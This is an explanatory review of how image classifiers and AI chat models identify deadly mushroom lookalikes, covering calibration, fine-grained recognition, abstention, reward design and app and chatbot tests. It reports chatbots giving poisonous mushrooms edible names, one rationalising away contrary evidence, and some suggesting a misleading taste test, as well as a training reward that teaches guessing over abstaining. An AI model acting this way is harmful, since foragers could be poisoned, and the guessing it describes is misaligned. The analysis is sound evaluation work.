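A more promising approach is to use knowledge from outside the training data. For each edible species, a developer can use field guides to list its dangerous lookalikes, then check that the model has trained on them and that the test set contains enough of them. If any lookalike fails either check, the app should not answer "edible" for that species. Once the model has trained on a lookalike, it is an ordinary confusable class, and the other methods have a chance of working. This approach can't protect against a lookalike that the field guides omit, such as one that has recently spread to the region.

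### Asking a model how sure it is

A multimodal model, which accepts both text and images, can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. The training data of a general multimodal model probably includes text about death caps, so the species is less likely to be entirely new to it. But the model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. It cites evidence that stated confidence is systematically too high and becomes less informative on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

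*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated and calibrated confidence in four language models working with text. The expected calibration error was 16 to 27 percentage points for stated confidence and 3 to 11 for calibrated confidence, though stated confidence still helped predict when the models would abstain. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) notes that multimodal models are often overconfident too, and proposes calibrating their stated confidence together with the probabilities of the words they generate.

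For lookalikes, it matters whether the uncertainty is about the picture or the reasoning. A model may have learned that a white cup suggests an *Amanita* but be unable to detect whether the mushroom in the picture has one. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to report the two kinds of confidence separately and combines them with the harmonic mean, which gives more influence to the lower number. If a model reports 50% confidence in what it sees and 99% in its reasoning, the result is 66%. That is below the ordinary average of about 75%, but still too high if both steps must be right and their errors are independent, because the chance of a correct answer is then just under 50%.

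Even a model with well-calibrated confidence can abstain at the wrong times if it ignores the stakes. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current language models may fail to adjust their abstention to the risk, and Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) found in *RealBirdID* that models that identify birds better are not necessarily better at deciding when to abstain. An app can avoid relying on the model's judgment of the stakes by asking it only for the probability of each dangerous species and using ordinary code to apply the rule that weights each error by its harm.

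## What fine-grained recognition research offers

Fine-grained recognition is the task of telling apart closely related classes, such as species in one genus, by small differences. Fine-grained methods are meant to help a model tell a death cap from a field mushroom, whereas uncertainty scores help detect when it can't. Most of these methods can succeed only if the photograph shows a feature that distinguishes the two.

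Fine-grained recognition is hard because different species can look alike while members of one species vary with age, pose and light. *Fast Fine-grained Image Classification via Weakly Supervised Discriminative Localization* (He, Peng and Zhao, 2017) gives two examples from birds. People struggle to tell a fish crow from three other black birds, and four photographs of the Laysan albatross look quite different from one another. Training photographs are also scarce. *Pairwise Confusion for Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (Dubey, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports about 30 per species in CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 200 kinds of bird, compared with about 1,200 per class in ImageNet.

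Confusion between similar classes accounts for much of the error that remains in good classifiers. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program to sort the errors of 962 models. They grouped classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, such as the cornet and the French horn, into 161 groups. An error counted as fine-grained if the predicted class and the correct one were in the same group. Such errors made up as much as 88% of the total for organisms and 50% for manufactured objects, after the program set aside cases where the label was at fault. A panel of experts had earlier reviewed 378 errors by one strong model and called 242 (64%) fine-grained. The program found 224 among the same errors.

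Peychev and colleagues treat these errors as minor because the model has at least recognised the type of thing in the picture. That makes sense for musical instruments, but by the same standard, labelling a death cap "field mushroom" is a minor error and labelling it "teapot" is a severe one, even though only the first could kill someone.

### Finding the cue

The simplest improvement is to give the classifier a higher-resolution image. Image classifiers commonly shrink a photograph to between 224 and 448 pixels on each side. If a mushroom cap 10 cm wide fills half the width of a 224-pixel image, each pixel covers about 0.9 mm, so thin gills and faint wrinkles blur together. At 896 pixels, each one covers about 0.2 mm. The extra detail helps if the camera recorded the gills, but a photograph taken from above doesn't show them at any resolution.

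A program can also find the important parts of an object and examine each one separately. Part-based R-CNN, an early method described by He and colleagues, starts with thousands of candidate rectangles in each picture. Trained detectors pick out the rectangles that contain the whole object and its parts, and the program checks that the parts are plausibly placed relative to each other. For a mushroom, it could enlarge the cap, the stem and the base, so that a cup a few pixels wide has more influence on the answer. Somebody has to mark the parts in the training photographs, which is slow. But if the stem-base detector finds nothing, the app can ask for another photograph.

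He and colleagues avoid the marking by training the network to locate informative regions from species labels alone. Their program makes an attention map, which scores each position in the picture by how much the features there contribute to the classification. It keeps the positions above a threshold, draws a box around the largest connected area, and trains a second network to find such areas in new pictures. The threshold adapts to each picture, so every training photograph gets a box, even one in which the base of the stem is buried. The second network is therefore never trained on an example in which the decisive part is marked as missing.

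Bilinear pooling captures which features occur together at the same position in a picture. A network calculates a list of features at each position, such as how white it is and how much it looks like gills. Ordinary pooling averages each feature over the whole picture. Suppose one photograph shows white gills under a brown cap and another shows brown gills under a white cap, with the same average amounts of white, brown, gill and cap. Ordinary pooling gives the same result for both. Bilinear pooling multiplies every pair of features at each position before averaging, so the product of "white" and "gill" is high only for the white gills. With 512 features, this gives 262,144 products. If the gills are out of view, the products that involve them contain no useful evidence.

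In Dubey and colleagues' comparison, a bilinear network, which uses special pooling, identified 84.1% of the CUB-200-2011 birds, against 78.2% for ResNet-50, a general-purpose network. DenseNet-161, also general-purpose, reached 84.2%, so a better general-purpose network can improve accuracy as much as a specialised design.

Location and season can help even when the photograph lacks the cue. A range map gives the probability that each species occurs at a place, so it may distinguish two lookalikes if only one grows there. The date may do the same if only one fruits in spring. Neither helps much when both species grow in the same wood in the same month. A developer should avoid giving a deadly species zero probability outside its mapped range, because maps can lag behind a spreading species. By Bayes' rule, the probability would then stay at zero however clearly the photograph showed a death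 cap.

Another option is to train on hard pairs, the classes that a model most often confuses. Arino and Kikuta did a version of this with their second set of classifiers, which separated each class only from its close neighbours. Hard pairs matter in testing too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave multimodal models four possible labels for each picture. Accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong options were classes that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one than when they were random. A test that offers only "bicycle" and "teapot" as alternatives to "death cap" therefore doesn't show whether a model can rule out "straw mushroom".

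The labels for hard pairs are also the least reliable. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but left out most wildlife that takes expertise to identify, because earlier work had found it extremely hard to annotate. If the people who labelled the training photographs confused two species, a model trained on their labels will repeat the mistake.

### Why lower a model's confidence on purpose?

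Training on a hard pair pushes the network to find the distinguishing cue if it is visible, but if the cue is missing, the network can still reduce its training error by memorising something irrelevant. Suppose two training photographs show nearly identical caps, one labelled "death cap" and the other "field mushroom". Cross-entropy training keeps rewarding the network for greater confidence in each label, and the network may gain that confidence by learning that one photograph has an oak leaf in the corner, which won't help with the next death cap. Dubey and colleagues suspected that this happens often in fine-grained recognition, where training sets are small.

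Their remedy, pairwise confusion, penalises the network for giving very different answers to photographs from different classes. For two training photographs, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = cross-entropy for photograph 1 + cross-entropy for photograph 2 + λ × Σ(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives a class in each photograph, the sum runs over all classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the photographs have different labels. In an invented example with two classes and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.98 if the network gives each correct label a probability of 99%. The loss is lowest, at 0.81, when that probability is about 81%. Confidence above that level increases the loss, so training does less to make the network memorise the oak leaf.

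Pairwise confusion improved accuracy on all six fine-grained datasets that Dubey and colleagues tried. On CUB-200-2011, DenseNet-161's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.9%. To test whether resemblance between classes explained the gains, they compared 117 dog breeds from ImageNet with 117 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Depending on the network, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points for the dogs and by 0.2 to 0.8 points for the random classes. The networks also relied more on the object itself. In one picture, a network with ordinary training gave considerable weight to a cartoon bird beside the real one, and training with pairwise confusion largely removed that weight.

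The penalty lowers the network's confidence but doesn't necessarily make that confidence accurate. In the invented example, the network gives 81% even when a clear cue makes the answer certain, because the penalty applies to any two photographs with different labels, however different they look. An app that used these probabilities in the cost rule would calculate a 19% chance of death for every field mushroom and refer them all. Developers should therefore recalibrate the network on held-out photographs after this kind of training. Dubey and colleagues measured accuracy, and their results don't show whether the network's confidence falls specifically when the cue is missing.

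### Real animals and toy ones

A model can also fail to use a cue that its features contain. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, tested this with about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of lookalikes, across 16 categories including cats, snakes and cars. The lookalikes were toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances, such as a pattern that looks like a face.

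Despite the title, the study tested only one model, a small version of CLIP. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and it turns both into lists of numbers called embeddings. To decide whether a picture showed a real snake or an object that looks like one, the researchers compared its embedding with those of two phrases, one for each option, and chose the closer. With the best pair of phrases, CLIP was right 81% of the time, compared with about 58% for always answering "lookalike".

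The researchers then calculated the average embedding of the real pictures and of the lookalikes in each category, and took the difference. Averaging these differences over 15 categories gave a general direction from "real" to "lookalike", which they tested on the remaining category. Using this direction alone was right about 88% of the time, and combining it with a phrase raised the figure to about 95%. Cohen and colleagues report the best of several settings, so the 95% may be a little optimistic. Still, the improvement shows that the embeddings already contained much of the evidence, and that using the phrases alone had not extracted it.

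If an app confuses two mushroom species, its developer can train a simple classifier on the network's features for just those two. If the classifier separates new photographs well, the features already contained the information needed to tell the species apart. But a direction learned from other pairs of mushrooms probably wouldn't transfer as well as the toy-versus-real direction did. Toy snakes and toy cats differ from the real animals in similar ways, such as their material and texture, whereas the cup at the base of a death cap distinguishes it from a field mushroom but not from a straw mushroom, which also has one.

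### Coarser answers

When a model can't name the species, it may still be able to give a safer, less specific label, such as the genus. The probability of a genus is the sum of the probabilities of its species. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 50% chance of showing a death cap, 45% of showing another *Amanita* species, and 5% of showing an *Agaricus*. If the developer requires 90% confidence, "death cap" fails but "*Amanita*" passes with 95%. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) calls a rule of this kind "Climbing" because it starts at the predicted species and moves up the tree of classes until the confidence is high enough.

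Lawrence and colleagues also tried a shortcut with CLIP. They listed genus names as options alongside the species and counted choosing a genus as declining to name the species. This worked much worse than adding up the probabilities.

Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, worked out how to choose the level when a developer requires a certain accuracy on average. Each label earns a reward for being informative, measured in bits:

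reward = log₂(number of species in total) − log₂(number of species the label covers)

With eight species, a species name earns 3 bits, a genus of four earns 1, and "mushroom" earns 0. The model chooses the label with the highest value of (reward + λ) × probability, where a larger λ favours safer labels. For the photograph above, the values are:

| λ | "Death cap" | "*Amanita*" | "Mushroom" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
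| 0 | **1.50** | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | **2.85** | 2.00 |
| 30 | 16.50 | 29.45 | **30.00** |

The program searches for the λ that just reaches the required accuracy on labelled pictures outside the training data. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet classes, Deng and colleagues required 90% accuracy from a classifier that had named only 41.5% of the pictures correctly. It then gave an exact class for 28% of the pictures, a coarser one for 55%, and the useless answer "entity" for 17%. Classifiers are much more accurate now, but the method works with any model that produces probabilities.

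A coarser answer can be correct even for a class that was missing from the training data. When Deng and colleagues removed five classes from training, including the German shepherd, their classifier often still gave images of those classes a correct broader label. Similarly, a model trained on several *Amanita* species might label an unfamiliar one "*Amanita*", but a model trained without any *Amanita* wouldn't have that label.

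The required accuracy is an average over all pictures. *Combining Deep Universal Features, Semantic Attributes, and Hierarchical Classification for Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) points out that the method will therefore sometimes neglect difficult classes while doing well on easy ones. The neglected classes could be the deadly ones, as with the average guarantee for conformal sets.

### Grouping by harm

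A correct but coarser answer may not help someone decide whether to eat a mushroom, because taxonomy groups species by descent rather than danger. The label "*Amanita*" covers both deadly and edible species. Death caps and straw mushrooms belong to different families, so a model that can't distinguish them needs a label broader than family to cover both.

The alternative is to apply the cost rule to the total probability of all the dangerous species, wherever they sit in the tree. With the earlier thresholds, the app answers "edible" if that total is at most 1 in 50,000, answers "dangerous" if it is at least 80%, and refers anything in between. The table compares the two approaches for four invented photographs, each with the probability split about evenly between two species. For the last photograph, the total for all dangerous species is below 0.001%.

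| The two likely species | Coarser answer by taxonomy | Answer by harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death cap and destroying angel | *Amanita* | Dangerous |
| Death cap and Caesar's mushroom, an edible *Amanita* | *Amanita* | Refer |
| Death cap and straw mushroom | Gilled mushroom | Refer |
| Field mushroom and gypsy mushroom | Gilled mushroom | Edible |

The taxonomy gives "*Amanita*" whether every likely species is deadly or one is good to eat. It gives "gilled mushroom" whether the two likely species are both edible or one is a death cap. Grouping species by harm separates these cases, and it can classify a mushroom as edible even when the model can't identify the species.

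Deng and colleagues' method could include harm groups, since it accepts any non-negative reward and lets a species belong to several groups, but they tested only the reward for information. Their formula also gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, so unlike the cost rule, it can't treat a false-safe error as worse than a false alarm.

The developer should still train the model on species and group the species afterwards. A model trained directly on "edible" and "poisonous" learns correlations between appearance and toxicity, and these correlations failed for the death cap in *Recognising when you don't know*. The species probabilities are also useful if somebody has already eaten the mushroom, because a doctor needs to know which poison is likely.

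### Birds that nobody can name from the photograph

RealBirdID, which Lawrence and colleagues published in March 2026, tests whether models can recognise when a photograph doesn't show enough to identify the species. They started with 1.4 million bird observations on iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload wildlife photographs and identify them together. A program searched the volunteers' discussions for cases where they agreed on the genus at best and explained what was missing. An expert on birds checked some of these cases, and the researchers used the results to improve the search. This produced 3,253 photographs in which the species couldn't be identified because only the bird's call could settle it, the angle or an obstruction hid the relevant part, or the picture was too poor. Crows and ravens were the most common group.

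For comparison, the researchers collected 31,885 answerable photographs from the same genera, covering 3,442 species. They asked multimodal models "What is the species of this bird?" and compared them with encoders, which are models like CLIP that match pictures to a list of names. Four of the 16 models in the main comparison, with their accuracy on the answerable photographs, were:

| Model | Correct species | Correct genus |
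| --- | --- | --- |
| BioCLIP, an encoder trained on wildlife | 17.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 4.6% | 28.8% |

Every multimodal model named fewer than 13% of the species, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 identified the genus about half the time. A newer encoder, BioCLIP-2, named 41%, but more than half of the answerable photographs were in its training data. Lawrence and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the least possible reasoning, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the best current models may name far more of the birds.

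The results on abstention are more relevant to deadly lookalikes. The models' confidence barely separated the unanswerable photographs from the answerable ones. The best model, the encoder SigLIP, had an AUROC of 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The multimodal models scored between 39% and 46%. Measuring confidence by entropy or by the margin between the top two species, instead of by the highest probability, made little difference.

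Scores below 50% mean the models tended to be more confident about the photographs nobody could identify than about the answerable ones. This may be partly due to the choice of birds. The answerable photographs cover thousands of species, many of them obscure, while most of the unanswerable ones come from a few dozen genera that people often photograph. GPT-5 found the correct genus for 59% of the unanswerable photographs but only 46% of the answerable ones. A model could therefore be unsure about a clear picture of a rare bird and confident about a blurred crow. The comparison would be fairer if both sets contained the same species in the same proportions. But an app that used these confidence scores to decide when to abstain would face the same mixture of rare and common species.

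Lawrence and colleagues also tested whether the models would decline to answer in their written responses. When the question didn't mention that option, they usually named a species. The researchers then worded the same question in 15 ways. Depending on the wording, one model, InternVL3, typically abstained on 3% to 23% of the unanswerable photographs. Telling another model, Qwen2.5-VL, to refuse if unsure raised its average abstention rate from 15% to 67%, but also made the rate vary more between wordings. Gemma 3 hardly ever abstained under any instruction. A developer who tests an app with one wording therefore can't assume that it will abstain as often when users phrase the question differently.

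When models did abstain, they often gave the wrong reason. They tended to cite picture quality even when the real problem was the angle, and they almost never indicated that the bird's call was needed. The reason matters because it determines what the user should do next. A user told that a mushroom photograph is blurred will take a sharper one from the same angle, when the app needed a picture of the base of the stem.

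The researchers used range maps and a bird's location to shorten the list of possible species. This raised the average score for naming birds from 57 to 88 out of 100, on a measure that also gives credit for correct coarser answers. However, the shorter lists almost always contained only species from the correct genus. Real places have birds from many genera, so an app that had only the location would probably gain less. The maps also helped the encoders separate answerable from unanswerable photographs, but made the multimodal models worse at it. A list of the crows that live nearby makes it easier to guess the right species, but not to detect that the photograph can't distinguish them.

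### Training a model to be specific

Multimodal models can also be too vague. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, asked Qwen2.5-VL to identify cars and aircraft without giving it a list of options. About three-quarters of its answers were correct but very general, like calling a Samoyed a dog. The model could often be more specific, however. Taking the best of 64 attempts at each picture raised the share with the exact name or a more specific one from 4% to 33%.

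Telling the model to be specific made it more specific but also more often wrong. Angheben and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. Their method, SpeciaRL, aims to reward answers only as specific as the model can get right:

1. The model answers the same question about a training picture ten times.
2. Another language model ranks each answer as wrong, an abstention, very general, slightly too general, exact, or more specific than the label.
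3. The best of the ten answers sets the standard for that picture, though never higher than "exact".
4. Every answer that meets the standard earns 1, and the others earn 0. If all ten are wrong, an abstention would earn 1.

If the best answer was "dog", the model earns the reward for "dog". If one of the ten was "Samoyed", then "dog" earns nothing. The researchers trained the model on 3,000 bird photographs and tested it on other subjects:

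| Test pictures | Training | Exact or more specific | Correct but broader | Abstained | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, food and pets | None | 39.5% | 43.7% | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| Flowers, food and pets | Reward only for exact answers | 56.8% | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Flowers, food and pets | SpeciaRL | 69.0% | 15.8% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Cars and aircraft | None | 4.0% | 87.3% | 0.6% | 8.1% |
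| Cars and aircraft | Reward only for exact answers | 25.9% | 57.4% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Cars and aircraft | SpeciaRL | 26.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 14.5% |

On flowers, food and pets, the model became much more specific without making more errors. On cars and aircraft, where the classes are closer together, its error rate rose from 8.1% to 14.5%. It also stopped abstaining.

The reward helps explain why, because the best of ten answers sets the standard, and that answer may be a lucky guess. Suppose a photograph from above could equally well show a death cap or a field mushroom, and the model picks one at random each time. At least one of ten guesses will be right 99.9% of the time, so the standard for that picture will almost always be the exact species. "I can't tell" then earns nothing, while guessing earns 1 half the time. Training would therefore teach the model to guess when it should abstain.

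Angheben and colleagues also tried a reward that gives 1 for an exact answer, 0.75 for a slightly general one and 0.5 for a very general one. On flowers, food and pets, this reduced the share of wrong answers to 12.6%, lower than with SpeciaRL, and 64.7% of answers were still exact or more specific. The researchers preferred SpeciaRL because it scored slightly higher on a measure that weights specificity and correctness equally, but for deadly lookalikes the lower error rate matters more.

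Even partial credit treats all wrong answers alike. A developer could instead subtract a large penalty, such as 100 points, whenever the model names an edible species and the true one is deadly. Answering "field mushroom" for the photograph from above would then score 1 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −49.5, so abstaining would be better even if it scored zero.

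## Mushrooms

Several deadly mushrooms besides the death cap have an edible lookalike, and the features that distinguish the two vary from pair to pair. Asking for a photograph of the stem base helps an app identify death caps, which have a cup there, but it helps little with the fool's funnel, a small white mushroom of lawns and meadows that has no cup.

### What a photograph misses

| Deadly mushroom | Edible twin | What usually separates them |
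| --- | --- | --- |
| Fool's funnel (*Clitocybe rivulosa*) | The miller | White spores (the miller's are pink). The miller smells strongly of flour |
| Funeral bell (*Galerina marginata*) | Sheathed woodtuft | A silky, fibrous stem below the ring (the woodtuft's has small dark scales) |
| Deadly webcap (*Cortinarius rubellus*) | Chanterelle | Thin, separate gills and rust-brown spores (the chanterelle has blunt, forking ridges and pale spores) |

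A photograph from below shows the difference between gills and ridges, so the webcap should be the easiest of the three to detect. The scales on a woodtuft's stem show up only in a sharp close-up, and they can wear off. An ordinary photograph doesn't record smell or a spore print, although a miller's gills turn pinkish as the spores ripen.

The substrate, the material a mushroom grows from, sometimes helps tell lookalikes apart. It doesn't help with the funeral bell, which grows in the same places as the sheathed woodtuft, according to the medical site DocCheck. A mushroom on buried wood can also look as if it is growing from soil.

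Gill colour is almost the only difference that lay people can see between a death cap and a field mushroom, according to idw's German press release *App ID-Pilze hilft bei der Bestimmung*, because the bulb at the base of the stem is in the soil. In a young mushroom, a membrane still covers the gills. The Australian news report *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* says that apps do much worse on these "buttons" and on mushrooms already cleaned for cooking. Cleaning usually removes the base.

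### Perfect scores on an old table

Programs have classified mushrooms perfectly for decades when a person has recorded the features. The best-known example is the mushroom table in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which dates from 1987. It has 8,124 rows, each with 22 features and a label, edible or poisonous. The documentation that comes with the table lists four rules that together classify every row correctly. They label a mushroom poisonous if any of these is true:

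1. It has a smell other than almond or anise.
2. Its spore print is green.
3. It has no smell, its stem is scaly below the ring, and the stem above the ring is not brown.
4. It grows among leaves and has a white cap.

The first rule alone is 98.5% accurate and misses 120 of the 3,916 poisonous rows. Adding the second rule cuts the misses to 48, the third to 8, and the fourth to zero. Cap colour is the only feature in these rules that is reliably visible from above.

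The rules are useless for foraging. A young death cap with no noticeable smell, white spores, a smooth stem and a greenish cap meets none of the four conditions, so the rules would label it edible. The table covers *Agaricus* and *Lepiota* but no *Amanita*. Its rows describe hypothetical specimens based on a field guide, so none is dirty, broken or partly eaten. Because the 8,124 rows cover only 23 species, a random split puts rows from the same species into both the training and the test data, so a perfect score doesn't measure how well the program classifies species missing from its training data.

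Field photographs are much harder to classify. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) contains about 350,000 observations that people sent to the Atlas of Danish Fungi over 20 years. Experts labelled the species, in some cases using DNA. The researchers trained networks on photographs taken up to the end of 2021 and tested them on photographs from 2023. The best network named the correct species for 70.2% of the test photographs and included it in its top three for 83.2%.

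The networks were far less accurate on rare species. A species' F1 score combines the share of its photographs that a network names correctly with the share of photographs given that name that really show the species. The best network's F1 score, averaged so that every species counts equally, was only 39.8%. For species with fewer than five training observations, the best method tested named 21.8% of the photographs correctly. A deadly species that people seldom photograph could be in this group.

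Picek and colleagues then gave a network some facts that a photograph may not show. On a smaller set of six genera, adding the habitat raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, the substrate by 1.2 and the month by 0.9. Adding all three raised accuracy by 3.6 points and the average F1 score by 7.5, so they probably helped most with rare species. These gains are modest compared with those from smell in the UCI table, but the Danish records don't include smell.

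### Tests of identification apps

The photographs in an app test matter as much as the apps. Hodgson and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, used pictures of 78 specimens that people had sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in the Australian state of Victoria in 2020 and 2021. Many of the mushrooms were therefore ones that somebody had eaten or might have eaten. An expert confirmed each species, and three researchers independently tested each app:

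| App | All specimens named correctly | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The app with the worst score on poisonous mushrooms in general had the best score on death caps, so a ranking by overall accuracy can mislead someone who mainly wants to avoid death caps. But the differences may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% ran from 0 to 100%. The sample size of 78 specimens would by itself give an interval of about 38% to 60%. The much wider interval suggests that the three researchers got very different results from the same app.

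The apps have changed since 2021, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The Australian news report describes a newer study in *npj Science of Food* that tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. According to the report, the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. The test used about two photographs per species, which is enough to compare the tools overall but too few to show how often any of them misses a death cap.

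Neither set of figures separates harmless mistakes from deadly ones. Calling a death cap a destroying angel counts as an error, although the forager would still leave it alone. The news report also describes how apps reduce a ranked list of probabilities to a single name, which hides the uncertainty from the user. A forager who sees only "field mushroom" cannot know that "death cap" was ranked second.

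Many apps have also covered too few species. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* listed popular apps that, in October 2021, recognised 210, 530 and 900 species. The main FungiTastic dataset has 2,829 species, most of them from Denmark. An app that covers fewer species is more likely to lack the deadly lookalike of an edible one.

### Chat models that have to answer

General chat models can also identify mushrooms, and many people already have one on their phone. The software company Quesma tested them on 1,040 photographs from FungiTastic. It chose 55 species that grow in Poland, 36 edible and 19 poisonous, with up to 20 photographs of each. Every model had to reply with only the Latin names of the five most likely species, so it couldn't add a warning.

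Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest in Quesma's follow-up test, with a correct first guess for 65% of the photographs. Its five guesses included the correct species for 85%. GPT-6 Astra scored 54% on the first guess and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51%. The models had no special training for this task, whereas the networks of Picek and colleagues had trained on hundreds of thousands of Danish fungus photographs.

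The mistakes on deadly species varied a lot. The table gives results across the models in the first test:

| Deadly species | Named correctly | Given an edible species' name | Edible species named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette, ochre brittlegill |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft, velvet shank |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller, field mushroom |
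| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle, American slippery jack |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling, fairy ring champignon |

The other answers named inedible or poisonous species, or gave no usable name. The models recognised the fool's funnel six times as often as the fatal dapperling, but they also mistook the funnel for an edible species more often. When they got the dapperling wrong, they often chose another poisonous species, which is a much safer mistake. The table also includes several classic mistakes that human foragers make, such as confusing the funeral bell with the woodtuft and a webcap with the chanterelle.

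Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate models in the first test, identified about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms as edible species. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model, did so for more than a third. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low error rate, but Quesma attributes this to how often it declined to guess.

Quesma also added a hint that the photographs came from Denmark. This didn't help, perhaps because most of these lookalikes grow there alongside the edible species they resemble.

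### What changes when they can reply freely

In a second test, which was closer to ordinary use, Quesma showed nine models 360 photographs of the 19 poisonous species and asked, "What mushroom is that?" Only one of the 3,240 replies gave a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible one without any warning. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim, which can kill, as a shiitake. Four other replies made mistakes that Quesma considered serious but included some caution.

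The mushroom in the picture also seemed to be growing from soil, whereas shiitake grow on wood. Gemini's shiitake reply attributed this to buried wood, which can make shiitake look as if they are growing from the ground. The soil was still evidence against that answer.

Some models became less specific when they could answer freely. GPT-6 Astra named the correct species for 54% of the poisonous mushrooms when it had to give a name, but only 32% in free replies. Claude Opus 5 fell from 36% to 28%. Gemini 3.8 Flash still named 64% correctly in free replies. An ordinary accuracy table would rank Astra's free replies far below Gemini's, even though Astra was more cautious.

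One of the three photographs Quesma chose to illustrate the replies shows a death cap from directly above. The cap is olive-brown, slugs have eaten part of the edge, and neither the stem nor the cup is visible. Only one of the nine models put the death cap first, and its reply included a warning that nobody could identify the mushroom safely from a single photograph taken from above. Six replies suggested an edible brittlegill (genus *Russula*) and included a warning not to eat it. The other two gave only *Russula* as the main answer, though one also mentioned the death cap and included advice to check for a cup. Quesma marked both as naming "a genus only", which is generous because the genus was wrong.

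Four of the replies mentioned tasting the mushroom, and some specified a tiny piece that the user should spit out. People who know brittlegills use this test because a mild taste suggests an edible species and a burning taste suggests an inedible one. Death caps taste pleasant, so the test would mislead a user who had found one. A check that is sensible for the species a model has guessed can make a wrong answer seem more credible.

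A warning that comes with every answer doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad ones. A request for more evidence could be more informative if a model makes it mainly when it is wrong. Quesma measured how often the models asked for things like another photograph, a spore print or details of the habitat:

| Model | Correct species | Asked for more when right | Asked for more when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
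| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 5 appears able to detect its own errors, because it asked for more information in 96% of the cases it got wrong and only 31% of the rest. But it was wrong so often that its replies without a request were still unreliable. If every reply without the correct species counts as wrong, about 22% of these replies were wrong, compared with about 14% for Gemini. Astra asked every time it was wrong, so all its replies without a request were correct in this sample, but they made up only about 4% of its total.

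Every photograph in the second test showed a poisonous species, so the test doesn't measure how often the models wrongly warn people about edible mushrooms. With at most 20 photographs per species, one odd picture can change a species' score by five percentage points. Quesma designed the tests and published the results itself. The photographs came from a public collection that some models may have trained on.

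A careful forager would also provide more than a single photograph. Quesma quotes the instructions of an iNaturalist project on Californian fungi, which call for at least three pictures: one of the mushroom where it grows, one of the cap, and one of the stem and gills. Models would probably do better with all three. But the test does match what happens when someone takes one quick picture and asks whether the mushroom is safe to eat.

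### Scores that count the harm

A test can give each kind of mistake its own cost. For N mushrooms with true species y and predicted species ŷ, the score is:

average cost = (1/N) × Σ W(y, ŷ)

FungiCLEF, an annual contest in recognising fungi that uses the same Danish atlas, has set W at 100 when a program gives a poisonous mushroom an edible name and at 1 when it gives an edible mushroom a poisonous name. Confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones adds nothing to this score. Picek and colleagues include a similar task in FungiTastic, which penalises giving a poisonous species an edible name much more heavily than the reverse because the reverse error "at worst means an empty basket".

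Under the contest's penalties, even the most accurate models in Quesma's first test could do worse than a program that labels every mushroom poisonous. About 360 of the 1,040 photographs show poisonous species. If a model gives 12% of them an edible name, it makes about 43 mistakes with a penalty of 100 each, or about 4.2 per photograph. The program mislabels the 680 or so edible mushrooms, with a penalty of 1 each, or about 0.65 per photograph. The model would do better than the program only if a poisoning were less than about 16 times as bad as a wasted mushroom.

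The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Quesma asked them for the most likely species, not the safest decision. A developer could treat a mushroom as dangerous if any of a model's five guesses is poisonous. That would catch more death caps but also reject many more edible mushrooms.

A ratio of 100 to 1 is also low for a deadly mushroom. For a program that minimizes the expected penalty, it justifies the label "edible" whenever the chance of poison is below about 1%. A program that won the contest by following this ratio would still be far too willing to call mushrooms edible. FungiTastic's labels also have only two values and group inedible species with poisonous ones, so a penalty based on them is the same for calling a bitter but harmless mushroom edible as for calling a death cap edible.

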